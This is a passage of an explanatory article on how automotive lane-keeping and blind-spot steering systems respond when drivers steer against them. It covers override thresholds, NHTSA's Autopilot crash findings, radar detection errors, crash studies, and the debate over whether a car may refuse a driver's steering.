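| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops | By itself, once the driver has re-centred the car and stopped steering, sometimes after a lag |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops | The driver must switch it on again |

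IIHS calls a design cooperative if lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane, but the steering may still not feel cooperative. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, note that some systems stay on but resist so strongly that drivers complain of having to fight them. Some carmakers deal with this by starting with high resistance and reducing it rapidly as the driver keeps turning the wheel. The system then firmly resists small accidental movements but soon yields to a driver who keeps steering. Mueller and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which pattern of resistance feels most cooperative to drivers.

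### Designs that adapt to the driver

A fixed threshold treats a given torque the same way whatever the driver intends. Haptic shared control, in which the driver and the system sense each other's torque through the wheel, allows a more gradual response. Researchers have used it to look for signs of conflict in the steering, account for the driver's alertness and combine the driver's steering commands with the system's.

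#### Detecting a lane change from sustained conflict

The 2015 cooperative-status system weakens its assistance when the driver resists, then moves its target path into the next lane. To detect the conflict, it multiplies each torque, the driver's and its own, by the car's lateral speed. The result is positive if the torque acts in the direction the car is moving sideways and negative if it acts against that motion. The system averages the results over a short time to filter out brief jolts. If the driver's average is positive and the system's is negative, the car is moving the way the driver is steering, despite the system's resistance.

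The researchers tested the conflict-based system in a desktop simulator at 60 km/h, with two overtaking scenarios and five men aged 22 or 23 in each. They compared it with unassisted driving and with a simpler system that moved its target lane whenever the time to line crossing fell below 1.5 seconds. When the drivers stayed in lane, both systems kept the car closer to the centre. In the scenario with short overtakes, the typical distance from the centre was 0.35 m without assistance, 0.22 m with the conflict-based system and 0.11 m with the simpler one. In the longer overtakes, the conflict-based system raised the drivers' average peak torque from 1.8 to 2.3 N·m, or about 12 N at the rim of a 0.19 m wheel. That is a small effort for a lane change, less than half the force needed to hold against a 5 N·m correction.

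The simpler system did as well or better on lane position, but its torque changed sharply when it switched lanes. The researchers point out that this is a problem if a driver starts to change lanes and then decides not to. A more basic problem for lane keeping is that a drifting car also comes within 1.5 seconds of the line, and this system would then guide it into the next lane.

The conflict-based system could make a similar mistake. To allow for sensor noise, it treats the driver as leading unless her average falls below −0.2, so a driver who applies no torque also counts as leading. If a car with a sleeping driver drifted sideways against the assistance for long enough, the system could classify the drift as a conflict and weaken its correction. The experiment could not reveal this because every participant was awake and overtaking on purpose. It also did not include sensor noise or bends.

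#### Giving an alert driver more authority

Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree*, add information about the driver's state. Their paper appeared online in 2020, but the newest work it cites is from 2015, so the design is probably older than the date suggests. The controller calculates a steering torque and multiplies it by a weight between 0.25 and 1. The weight depends on a measure of driver activity:

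activity = 1 − exp(−(2*T*)³ × *S*³)

*T* is the driver's torque as a share of the most she can apply, and *S* is her state according to the driver monitoring, from 0 for distracted or tired to 1 for fully attentive. The weight is lowest when activity is about 0.5, and rises towards 1 when activity is very low or very high. The equations give these values:

| Driver's torque, share of maximum | Driver's state | Weight on the system's torque |
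|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 1.00 |
| 45% | Attentive (1) | 0.25 |
| 45% | Partly attentive (0.5) | 0.83 |
| 45% | Distracted or tired (0) | 1.00 |
| 80% | Attentive (1) | 0.97 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. In the most relevant test, a simulated driver on a straight road tried to change lane, and the controller had no information about the plan. For the first five seconds, the monitoring signal indicated that the driver was distracted or tired, so the system applied its full weight and prevented the lane change. When the signal switched to fully attentive, the weight dropped to 0.25 and the driver changed lane without difficulty. A fixed torque threshold could not have distinguished the attentive driver from the distracted or tired one.

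The test assumed that the monitoring was always right and up to date. On the road, a driver may look up from her phone, see a stopped lorry and swerve at once. If the monitoring still classed her as distracted, the system would oppose the swerve at full strength.

The last row of the table shows another problem. The designers raised the weight at high activity because they expected a driver who is working very hard to need help. That makes sense on a sharp bend, where the driver and the system steer the same way. But when the system opposes the driver's steering, an attentive driver who pushes with 80% of her strength meets nearly four times as much resistance as one who pushes with 45%. In an emergency swerve, the driver who pushes harder should meet less resistance.

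#### Disagreeing about the manoeuvre or only about the path

Drivers can resist the system's steering without wanting to leave the lane. Mbanisi and colleagues distinguish a conflict over the manoeuvre, in which the driver wants to overtake but the system steers to stay in lane, from a conflict over the path, in which both are changing lane but the system turns more sharply than the driver would. They used a computer model of a mid-sized man whose arms could be relaxed or tense, and checked the arms' response against measurements from eight people.

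When driver and system agreed completely, the driver's peak steering torque fell from 2.47 to 1.04 N·m. When they disagreed about the manoeuvre, the motor reached its 5 N·m cap, and the peak force on the relaxed driver's right hand was 30.1 N, compared with 4.2 N when they agreed. The driver still completed the overtake, but the car strayed up to 0.64 m from the intended path, compared with 0.25 m without a conflict. The paper attributes the largest path error to the relaxed driver in one place and to the tense driver in another. A car in the middle of its lane may have 0.85 m on each side, and a 0.64 m error would use most of that. A driver can therefore prevail over the system and still control the car's path poorly.

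In the conflict over the path, the motor also reached its cap, although the driver and the system were steering into the same lane. The car followed the intended path more closely than without a conflict, but the sustained load on a tense driver's shoulder was about three times as high. This is a problem for any override test based on torque, because a driver who pushes back may only want a gentler curve. A system that treats her effort as a refusal would stop helping with a lane change she wanted. These results come from a model in which the driver's arms respond in a fixed way, while real drivers stiffen or relax as the situation develops.

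#### Adding the driver's steering to the system's

Shoji and colleagues use a different method to keep the driver and the automated system from steering against each other. Their software calculates how far the driver's torque would turn the wheel in ordinary manual driving and adds that angle to the one the automated system has requested. The motor follows the sum, so the driver can steer away from the planned path without switching anything off.

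A simulated spring pulls the wheel gently back towards the planned path. The driver feels through the wheel where the system is steering, and the car returns to that path if she lets go. In a test car on a winding road, a driver steered away from roadworks for about six seconds while the automated steering stayed on. The car followed its planned path accurately before and after. The paper presents this one drive as an example and reports no trial with ordinary drivers.

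The spring is useful when an arm slips or a drowsy driver nudges the wheel, because the deviation ends when the torque stops. After a deliberate lane change, it would pull the car back towards the old lane unless another part of the system had moved the planned path in time, so the design still depends on recognising lane changes. Shoji and colleagues leave that to the software that plans the route through traffic. They also provide for a selector that can shift authority towards the driver or the system. The selector could immediately give the system priority in an emergency.

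### Crashes after an unintended override

A driver can override a system without meaning to and without noticing. In the United States, NHTSA found many crashes in which this had happened in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (EA22-002). Autopilot combines Autosteer, a lane centring function, with adaptive cruise control, which holds the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Turning the wheel hard enough deactivated Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering.

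NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, counts 111 crashes in which the car left the road after the driver's input had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer. Investigators found these among 956 reported crashes, of which 467 were relevant and had enough data to assess. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on 55 of the 111 crashes, dating from January 2018 to August 2022. Some drivers had exceeded the override threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. Others had made intermittent steering movements that were enough to change the car's direction. In 43 of the 55 crashes, the impact came less than five seconds after the override. A car at 110 km/h travels about 150 m in five seconds. NHTSA recorded no deaths in the 111 crashes and one injury among the 55 examined in detail.

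The count doesn't measure how often overrides lead to crashes, because NHTSA did not know how many drivers overrode Autosteer without harm. It may also omit many crashes. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA inferred from vehicle data and crash circumstances that the overrides were inadvertent, and it words this conclusion cautiously.

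NHTSA blamed a combination of disengaged drivers and the design of the system. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then deactivated Autosteer, whereas the other makes NHTSA tested suspended lane centring and restored it without further action by the driver. In those cars, a careless nudge of the wheel might interrupt the help for a second or two, but Autosteer stayed off until the driver switched it on again, which she had no reason to do if she had not noticed the change.

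Resuming automatically does not fully solve the problem either. Super Cruise waits for the driver to bring the car back to the centre of the lane before it steers again, and a driver who does not realise that she has to steer won't do that.

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 for all its models with Autopilot. According to NHTSA, the remedy was meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion, where a driver is mistaken about what the system is doing. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy worked.

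### Whether deactivation discourages drivers from steering

The Tesla crashes and a survey by Mueller and colleagues are evidence against the claim that a system prevents mode confusion by switching off when the driver steers. Supporters of such systems reason that the driver either has lane centring or does not. Between August 2023 and March 2024, Mueller and colleagues questioned 1,260 American owners, about 315 for each of the four systems that IIHS had tested. After watching a video of a driver steering within the lane, most owners in every group said that their own system would stay on, but the Tesla and General Motors systems would have switched off.

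The survey also suggests that systems that switch off make people less willing to steer. The owners watched videos in which a car with lane centring switched on overtook a pickup truck towing a trailer. When the truck kept close to the lane line, owners of Ford and Nissan systems were 26% more likely than the others to say they would steer to one side, and 40% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. When the truck first swerved in and out of its lane, they were 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side and 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off. On an empty road, the two groups did not clearly differ in where they said they would keep their hands.

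The percentages for hands make the difference seem larger than it is, because few owners in any group would have driven past the truck hands-free. In the more dangerous case, the shares were 9% for Tesla, 11% for General Motors, 7% for Ford and 3% for Nissan. The owners were also responding to videos, and they may act differently at the wheel. The survey is weaker evidence for the cause of the difference than for the difference itself. Different kinds of driver may buy different makes, although the analysis allowed for how the owners said they normally drove. Drivers may plausibly learn not to touch the wheel if they have to switch the system on again after each touch. But most Tesla and General Motors owners believed that their system stays on when they steer, so few of them can have been knowingly avoiding the wheel for that reason.

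IIHS has nonetheless built the principle into its safety ratings. Its 2024 test procedure expects lane centring to encourage drivers to share the steering, because a system that switches off when the driver steers may discourage them from staying physically involved. Lane keeping assist acts only occasionally, so drivers have less chance to form such a habit. The stronger reason for it to stay on after an override is that the driver may need its next correction.

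### Claims that lane assist overpowered a driver

After serious crashes, people sometimes suspect that the car overpowered the driver's steering. Lane assist became part of the public debate after seven young people died in a crash in Romania in January 2026. Flash.gr's *Σύστημα Lane Assist*, a Greek article written during the investigation, leaves the cause to the authorities and their experts, who were examining evidence that included published video. It reports no official finding that lane assist contributed to the crash, so that suspicion is unproven.

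According to the article, lane keeping alone is extremely unlikely to cause a serious collision, because the driver can always overcome it by applying more force. This is a general argument about the technology, not evidence about this car. If a system stays within the 50 N limit, a driver who pushes harder than that can turn the wheel against it. But she may lose a fraction of a second, be startled by the system's push, or steer too far when the resistance fades.

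Investigators would need synchronized records of torsion bar torque, motor torque, steering angle and system status to tell these possibilities apart. Video of the car's path cannot show whether the driver or the motor turned the wheel.

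## When the next lane is occupied and the driver has not seen it

An override test treats firm steering as a reason to yield, which makes sense if the system only has to detect whether the driver means to leave the lane. But suppose the driver in the motorway scene signals and steers steadily to the left without looking, while a motorcycle rides beside her rear door. Every cue to a deliberate lane change is present, and the system would correctly detect that she means to cross, but she would stay in her lane if she knew about the motorcycle.

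The driver's indicator and steering show that she intends to change lanes, but not whether she has seen the vehicle in the next lane, because she would use them the same way if she had checked and found the lane empty. Clear evidence of her intention makes the case more urgent, because a drifting car may wander back, but a driver who is changing lanes keeps going until the car is in the next one.

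Drivers often change lanes without checking the blind spot. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* cites a study on real motorways in which younger drivers checked it in 53% of lane changes and older drivers in 24%. In a simulator, the rates were 86% for drivers aged 21 to 31 and 41% for those aged 65 to 75. Most skipped checks do no harm, because the lane is usually empty or the driver has already seen the other vehicle in the mirror.

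### How blind spot intervention works

Blind spot intervention uses radar sensors in the rear corners of the car. Each emits radio waves and measures an object's distance from the delay of the echo, and its closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. The Mazda owner's manual page *i-ACTIVSENSE (Some Models)* gives the detection area as the lanes on both sides, from the rear part of the front doors to about 50 m behind the car.

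A single echo is unreliable, so the software links successive echoes into tracks, each with a position and a speed. It then assigns each track to a lane. The camera behind the windscreen detects only the lines ahead, so the software has to infer where the lanes run behind the car, for example from the path the car has just driven.

Next, the software predicts whether the two vehicles will be in the same place at the same time. If the other vehicle is alongside and travelling at the same speed, only the sideways gap matters. If it is approaching from behind, the prediction depends on how hard its driver would have to brake. Suppose a car is 30 m behind in the next lane and closing at 10 m/s. If its driver takes one second to react, 20 m remain, and braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, only 15 m remain and the driver has to brake at 7.5 m/s², close to the limit on a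 dry road. A driver who pulls out in front of a car closing at 10 m/s may have seen it and judged that there was room.

The warning usually comes in stages. A lamp in the door mirror lights up while a vehicle is in the detection area, whether or not the driver wants to change lane. If she then indicates towards that vehicle, the lamp flashes and the car also makes a sound or vibrates the steering wheel, as Mazda's *How to Use the Blind Spot Monitoring (BSM)* explains.

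According to NHTSA, if the car keeps moving towards the other vehicle, the system steers away from it, brakes the wheels on the side away from it, or does both. The system also has to release control at the right moment. A 1.8 m wide car that returns to its lane at 0.5 m/s with no further steering will cross the lane's 1.7 m of free space in 3.4 seconds and leave on the far side. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) therefore fails a system whose intervention makes the car leave the lane on the opposite side.

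### How the designs differ

| System | Speed range | If the driver is changing lane on purpose | How the intervention ends or gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | 60–140 km/h | Can steer back even with the indicator on | The description states no override condition |
| Honda | "Medium to high", without figures | Steers whether the indicator is on or off | Stops when the system judges the lane change safe |
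| Mazda | From about 56 km/h | Acts on attempted lane changes as well as drifts | Goes on stand-by if the driver brakes, or steers or accelerates abruptly |

Volvo Cars' *Steering assistance during collision risks from behind* covers cases where a driver signals and changes lane without noticing another vehicle. The system needs clearly visible lane lines. While it steers, the lamps in the door mirrors flash and a sound plays, even if the driver has switched off the ordinary blind spot warning.

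Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System* alerts a driver who drifts into another lane without signaling. Its *Lane Change Collision Mitigation* uses the front camera and corner radars, and works whether or not the indicator is on. Its steering is meant to prompt the driver to abandon the lane change, and the resistance ends when the system determines from its radar data that she can move over safely. Honda's description does not specify a steering effort that would override it.

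Some designs combine both rules in one function. Ta Nea, a Greek newspaper, describes an Active Lane Assist that works from about 60 to 200 km/h. The indicator normally stops it from steering on that side, but if it detects a vehicle in the next lane, it steers despite the indicator. (Another sentence in the article is hard to reconcile with this, because it has the system doing nothing when a driver leaves the lane without indicating and a collision threatens.)

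Mazda's *Emergency Lane Keeping (ELK)* lists Blind Spot Assist as one of four ELK functions, along with ordinary lane keeping and protection against leaving the road and meeting oncoming traffic. The conditions that put it on stand-by, according to Mazda's *Blind Spot Assist (Some Models)*, include abrupt steering, braking and acceleration. If a driver jerks the wheel to avoid a fallen ladder, the system does not resist, and it resumes by itself afterwards. But it also gives no help to a driver who pulls out abruptly after noticing slow traffic ahead, or who brakes behind a lorry and then swings out to pass it. The same actions are among the cues that cancel Mazda's ordinary lane departure warning, because the system treats them as signs of a deliberate lane change. In Blind Spot Assist, they switch off protection against an overlooked vehicle, although they are no evidence that the driver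 has seen it.

The system also goes on stand-by when several vehicles are in the detection area. This probably avoids errors in locating each vehicle, but it leaves the driver without help in dense traffic, where there are more vehicles to overlook.

*A Blind Spot Assistance System Based on Direct Yaw-Moment Control* (Hayakawa, Sato and Kobayashi, 2011) describes an early Nissan design that intervenes in this situation. The system uses the lane lines and the driver's actions to estimate whether she is changing lane. If she seems to be doing so while radar detects an object in the blind spot, the system produces a yaw moment, a turning effort on the whole car, in the direction opposite to the lane change.

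The driver overrides this turning effort differently if the system creates it with the brakes instead of a push at the steering wheel. If the brakes on one side apply 1,000 N at 0.8 m from the car's centreline, they create a turning effort of 800 N·m and slow a 1,600 kg car at about 0.6 m/s². With typical tyres and steering, the driver can cancel this turning effort by turning the steering wheel about six degrees further. The override is easy because she feels little extra resistance, but for the same reason, a driver who steers until the car goes where she wants may cancel the protection without realising it was there.

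None of these carmakers describes a system that cancels the driver's steering completely, but researchers have compared that design with warnings and milder resistance in a driving simulator.

### When the warning has to come

Two cars, each 1.8 m wide, are centred in adjacent lanes 3.5 m wide. The gap between their sides is 3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7 m, and the lane line is 0.85 m from each car. One driver begins to move towards the other car at 1 m/s.

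A warning works only through the driver. If she needs one second to react, the car travels 1 m sideways in that time. If she then slows the sideways motion at 2 m/s², it takes another 0.25 m to stop:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 m

Together that is 1.25 m of the 1.7 m gap, so the warning must come by the time the car has moved 0.45 m, when its tyre is still 0.40 m short of the line.

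Automatic steering does not have to wait for her reaction. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car needs 0.30 m plus the same 0.25 m to stop. It can therefore move 1.15 m before the system has to act, which puts the tyre 0.30 m past the line. The same calculation at lower speeds gives:

| Lateral speed | Latest point for a warning | Latest point for automatic steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.29 m past the line | 0.64 m past the line |
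| 0.7 m/s | 0.03 m past the line | 0.52 m past the line |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.40 m before the line | 0.30 m past the line |

A warning as the car reaches the line is early enough in a slow lane change. In a quick one, it has to come while the car is still well inside its lane, before the system can detect whether the driver means to leave. A driver who habitually keeps 0.45 m to the left of centre would be in the same place without changing lane. Warning every such driver whenever there was a vehicle alongside would produce constant warnings, but delaying the warning until a lane change was certain would make it too late.

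The mirror lamp does not need to estimate the driver's intention. It stays on while the next lane is occupied, and a needless light bothers the driver very little, but it only works if she looks at the mirror. The stronger warning usually depends on the indicator, and in the Gothenburg study by Jokhio and colleagues the indicator was still off at the start of two in five lane changes. In those cases, the stronger warning either never comes or has to rely on the car's movement, when much of the time to react has gone.

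The main technical argument for automatic steering as a backup to warnings is that it can be delayed until the tyre has crossed the line. By then, the car is about to hit something whether the driver is drifting or changing lane, so the system does not have to distinguish between the two.

Real cars have less room than the example allows, because it ends with the two cars' sides just touching and leaves out the mirrors. If each mirror sticks out by 0.2 m, the usable gap shrinks by 0.4 m. If the sideways deceleration builds up at the 5 m/s³ that ISO recommends for lane keeping, a car drifting at 1 m/s also travels about 0.19 m further before it stops moving sideways. Together, these changes move the latest point at which automatic steering can start from 0.30 m past the line to 0.29 m before it. At 0.5 m/s, that point is still about 0.15 m past the line.

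The other vehicle may also be closer to the line. A lorry 2.5 m wide leaves 0.5 m on each side of its lane, and a motorcyclist may ride equally close to the line. If the driver's car is moving sideways at 1 m/s, the warning must then come within the first 0.10 m of movement, even without the corrections for mirrors and a gradual build-up. No system could distinguish so small a movement from ordinary wandering by position alone. In a quick lane change towards a lorry, the system should therefore warn the driver before she turns the wheel or steer firmly afterwards.

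### What the radar gets wrong

A system that no longer takes the driver's intention into account depends heavily on detecting the other vehicle correctly. Guardrails are a well-known source of false detections. Radar measures how fast an object moves directly towards or away from the sensor, which makes most roadside objects easy to recognise. When the car is travelling at 30 m/s, for example, a post slightly behind it recedes quickly. But the nearest point of a long smooth rail is always directly beside the sensor, and its distance hardly changes, so the rail produces a radar signal much like that of a car keeping pace.

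Stationary objects can affect warnings that use the rear radar. Mazda says that its exit warning, which protects people getting out of a parked car, may react to guardrails, sidewalls and parked vehicles, and that its blind spot monitor may be temporarily restricted beside long, tall concrete walls or in a tunnel. Designers can filter out stationary objects, but the system may then miss a stopped vehicle in the next lane. Kia's *Emergency Steering*, which assists the steering at about 40 to 145 km/h when a vehicle or powered two-wheeler is in the next lane, does not work if that vehicle is stationary.

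A false echo from a rail right beside the car does limited harm, since the driver has no reason to steer into it. A rail on the far side of an empty lane causes a more serious problem if the software places it inside that lane, because the system then resists the driver as she moves into free space.

The software may also assign a vehicle detected by the radar to the wrong lane. According to Kia's manual, the detection range assumes a standard road width. A system set up for 3.5 m lanes, for example, would treat everything between 1.75 m and 5.25 m to the left of the car's centre as the next lane. Where roadworks narrow the lanes to 2.75 m, a car two lanes to the left has its centre 5.5 m away but its nearer side 4.6 m away, inside that zone. The system would then report that the next lane is occupied even when it is empty.

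Bends cause similar errors further behind the car. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, the lane 50 m behind the car lies about 2.5 m to one side of where it would be on a straight road, or most of a lane's width. A vehicle following in the same lane can appear to be in the next one unless the software corrects for the bend. The correction is hardest where the bend begins or ends, because the road behind curves differently from the road under the car.

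If the driver relies on the system, missing a vehicle is worse than falsely detecting one. *Blind Spot Monitoring System*, a guide to a Mazda monitor, warns that the monitor may not detect all vehicles, "especially a motorcycle". Motorcycles are narrow, usually return a weaker echo than cars, and may be anywhere across the width of the lane.

A motorcycle travelling 50 km/h faster than the car covers the 50 m detection range in 3.6 seconds, less time than many lane changes take. The driver can check her mirror, see nothing close and start to move, and already be at the line when the motorcycle comes into range. Whether it is then safer to return to her lane or continue may depend on where the rider is heading. If the rider has already begun to pass on the side she is leaving, turning back suddenly could put the rider in danger.

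### What a false intervention does

A false intervention on an empty motorway jolts the driver and delays her by a few seconds, but on a slip road that is about to end, it can prevent her from merging. At 90 km/h, a driver with 150 m of lane left has six seconds to move over. If the system mistakes a vehicle two lanes away for one beside her and keeps her in the lane for two seconds, she has four left, the duration of the shortest lane change that Yan and colleagues tested. She can then stop at the end of the lane, where traffic behind her may not expect it, or steer hard against the system with little room left.

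If a driver swerves around an obstacle towards an occupied lane, the radar cannot show which collision would be worse, because it faces sideways and backwards.

False interventions also annoy drivers. In an August 2025 survey of 2,024 Australian drivers whose cars had assistance features, six in ten said they disabled some of these, according to Insurance Business' *NRMA Insurance data shows rear-end crashes are Australia's most common collision*. The figure covers features from emergency braking to blind spot warning, so it does not show how many drivers turn off protection against a vehicle beside them.

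### What happens to lane-change crashes

The evidence for blind spot warnings is much better than the evidence for intervention. Five analyses of police-reported crashes have estimated how much warnings, or monitoring systems that mostly only warn, reduce lane-change crashes.

Cicchino (2018), in *Effects of blind spot monitoring systems on police-reported lane-change crashes*, compared crash rates per insured vehicle for the same models with and without optional blind spot monitoring, in 26 American states from 2009 to 2015. Cars with the system had 14% fewer lane-change crashes and 23% fewer lane-change crashes that caused injury.

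Keall and Newstead (2026), in *Estimated real-world safety benefits associated with blind spot monitoring systems*, found almost the same effect in newer cars. They studied crashes from 2019 to 2023 in five Australian states and New Zealand, involving vehicles built from 2018 onwards.

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) has analysed General Motors cars repeatedly. UMTRI (2019) used crash records from ten states, and UMTRI (2022) updated the estimate. The latest analysis, UMTRI (2026), matched equipment records for about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 with more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states.

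| Analysis | All lane-change crashes | Those with injury |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | 14% fewer | 23% fewer |
| UMTRI, 2019 | 26% fewer | – |
| UMTRI, 2022 | 16% fewer | – |
| UMTRI, 2026 | 13% fewer | – |
| Keall and Newstead | 15% fewer | 24% fewer |

Neither UMTRI nor Keall and Newstead knew how far each car had travelled, so as a substitute for distance they used crashes that the warning cannot affect, such as being struck from behind. If cars without the warning had 100 lane-change crashes for every 1,000 of these other crashes, and cars with it had 87, the estimated reduction would be 13%. UMTRI also adjusted for differences such as driver age, speed limit and weather.

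The agreement around 13 to 16% is reassuring, given the different countries, periods and methods. But the individual estimates are less precise than they look, with 95% confidence intervals of 3% to 26% for Keall and Newstead and 2% to 24% for the 2018 study. Both studies found a larger reduction in injury crashes, but Keall and Newstead's interval for injury crashes, 6% to 38%, overlaps widely with their interval for all crashes. The General Motors estimates fell from 26% to 13%, but this does not show that the warnings became less effective, because the cars and the crash data changed between the analyses.

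Blind-spot warnings prevent about one lane-change crash in seven, so intervention could still prevent many more. Some drivers never see the warning lamp, some react too late, and some have the warning switched off. *Blind-spot warnings reduce lane change crashes by 15 per cent*, an article from the Australian motoring site Drive, reports that the systems appeared to help men more than women, and that the researchers speculated that men check their mirrors less often. That explanation fits audible warnings, or cars that steer, better than a lamp in the mirror, which should be least helpful to drivers who don't look at it.

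There is no comparable crash figure for steering and braking interventions. Keall and Newstead's analysis suggested that active systems may work even better than warnings, but few of the cars had them. PARTS studied neither sideswipes nor blind spot systems. The closest figures are for ordinary lane keeping. UMTRI's 2022 analysis found that lane keeping assist with lane departure warning reduced same-direction sideswipes by 10%, and those with injuries by 16%. Those reductions probably come mainly from drivers who were drifting.

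Intervention is now reaching cheaper cars, which should eventually provide the missing data. GM (2026) lists Blind Zone Steering Assist as a feature of every 2027 Chevrolet Bolt. Lane-change crashes make up only 2.4% of all crashes in Australia and New Zealand, according to the Drive article, so the 15% reduction in these crashes amounts to 0.36% of all crashes. Doubling that would still prevent fewer than one crash in a hundred, while false interventions could affect any driver who changes lane.

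## Whether the system should be able to refuse the driver's steering

Suppose the driver in the motorway scene has missed the warning and is steering steadily towards the motorcycle. The car can follow her steering, make the steering wheel harder to turn, or keep the front wheels straight however she turns it.

The case for leaving the decision to the driver rests on human-centred automation, the principle that people must have final authority over the machines they work with. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, cite the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If this requirement means the human must always be in control, they write, a machine may warn the driver but may not act on its own.

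Inagaki (稲垣, 2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, an essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, defines soft protection as restraint that makes an apparently inappropriate action very hard to carry out but not impossible. The steering wheel becomes heavy, but a driver who pushes hard enough can still turn it.

Hard protection overrides the driver, either by locking the steering wheel or by setting the angle of the front wheels regardless of how the driver steers. Its supporters argue that drivers can ignore a warning or push through resistance, and that by the time they understand either one, it may be too late.

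Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has defended hard protection in principle but recommends soft protection for lane changes. He and his colleagues ran several of the experiments that compare the two.

### A warning, a heavy wheel and a refusal

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared three ways of responding when drivers in a simulator tried to change lanes with another vehicle in their blind spot. The system either sounded a warning, made the wheel heavier (soft protection), or cancelled the driver's input (hard protection). Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection.

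The English report of the comparison, *Design and evaluation of steering protection for avoiding collisions* (2013), adds that soft protection and the warning were almost equal in avoiding collisions. It concludes that designers can depart from the principle of final human authority in some contexts. The 2012 report is more favorable to soft protection, describing both kinds of steering action as effective.

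Drivers found hard protection as acceptable as the other two systems, which is surprising given the group's earlier work. In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) had compared warnings with automatic action in a moving-base simulator. Inagaki and Sheridan summarise later experiments, published in 2007 and 2008, in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to react to a slowing car. Drivers did not fully accept a system that blocked a lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them doing what they want.

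The type of hazard may explain the difference. In the lane-change case Inagaki and Sheridan describe, a faster vehicle is approaching from behind. The driver may have seen it and decided there was room, so a refusal overrules her judgement. If the vehicle is in her blind spot, she has probably made no judgement about it.

Soft protection may do no better than a warning because the driver cannot tell from a stiff wheel why it is stiff. Steering effort also changes with speed, road camber and crosswind, and in many cars the wheel resists when the driver crosses a dashed line into an empty lane. A driver who has learned to push through that resistance has good reason to push through it this time too. She may notice the motorcycle only if the resistance makes her look for it, and by then she has lost some of the time she needed to react.

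Stiffening the wheel also does little to bring the car back. If the extra torque is friction, it only makes the wheel harder to turn. A car already pointing towards the next lane keeps going that way until someone steers it back, and friction can make that correction harder too.

A sound or a message can give the driver the missing reason, but a sound also alerts her every time the system stiffens the wheel by mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that without the sound, a driver who isn't trying to change lane may never notice the mistake.

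### The argument from probabilities

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that a machine must sometimes be able to take authority without the driver's consent. Their model has two steps. The computer first detects that the driver is starting a lane change, then checks whether the next lane is safe. If the driver is changing lane and the lane is unsafe, the probabilities of avoiding an accident are:

- warning: *D* × *U* × *W*
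- soft protection: *D* × *U* × *R*
- hard protection: *D* × *U*

*D* is the probability that the computer detects the lane change, and *U* is the probability that it recognises the danger. *W* is the probability that the driver gives up the lane change because of the warning, and *R* is the probability that the driver gives it up because of the resistance. Since neither *W* nor *R can* be greater than one, hard protection always does at least as well as the warning or the resistance.

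With invented values of 0.95 for both *D* and *U*, hard protection prevents 90% of these accidents. If half of drivers heed a warning, a warning system prevents 45%. If 60% give way to a stiff wheel, a system that stiffens the wheel prevents 54%. Better sensors would help all three systems but would not remove the difference between them.

The computer can also mistake a safe lane for an unsafe one. All three systems are equally likely to make this error, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver and a falsely stiffened wheel makes her steer harder, while a false refusal prevents a lane change that she was right to make. Suppose the computer misjudges 2% of safe lanes, and one lane change in 1,000 is towards a vehicle that the driver has missed. Hard protection would then wrongly refuse about 19 lane changes in every 1,000 and rightly refuse 0.9.

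The argument depends on assuming that the steering intervention is reliable and that a driver who is kept in her lane has avoided the accident, which leaves out a collision with whatever is ahead. Inagaki and Sheridan also treat errors in detecting the lane change as independent of errors in checking the next lane, which lets them neglect the case in which the computer wrongly detects both a lane change and a danger. But at roadworks, a system that misjudges where the lane lines are could make both errors at once.

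The model's most important assumption is in its definition of "unsafe", which depends only on the lane the driver is entering. If there is a vehicle in that lane, her steering counts as inappropriate, whatever is happening in the lane she is leaving.

### When the tanker ahead brakes

Inagaki gives an example that the model cannot represent. A tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly in front of a driver, so close that even full braking will not prevent a collision. She swerves towards the next lane with no time to check whether it is clear. A vehicle is approaching in that lane, so the system locks the wheel or cancels her steering. She has no idea what is happening, turns the wheel harder and hits the tanker.

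Soft protection would let the driver overcome the resistance and risk a collision with the approaching vehicle. Inagaki considers it the safer choice for this reason, but he accepts that the accident will happen if her decision was a mistake.

More generally, he argues that a machine can't reliably identify the mistake. A driver who steers towards an approaching vehicle may not have seen it, may have judged it far enough away, or may have decided that it is the lesser danger. In all three cases she steers as she means to, and only her reasons differ. Pressing the accelerator instead of the brake is easier to recognise as an error, because the driver didn't intend the action itself. Inagaki therefore accepts hard protection against strong acceleration in a car park.

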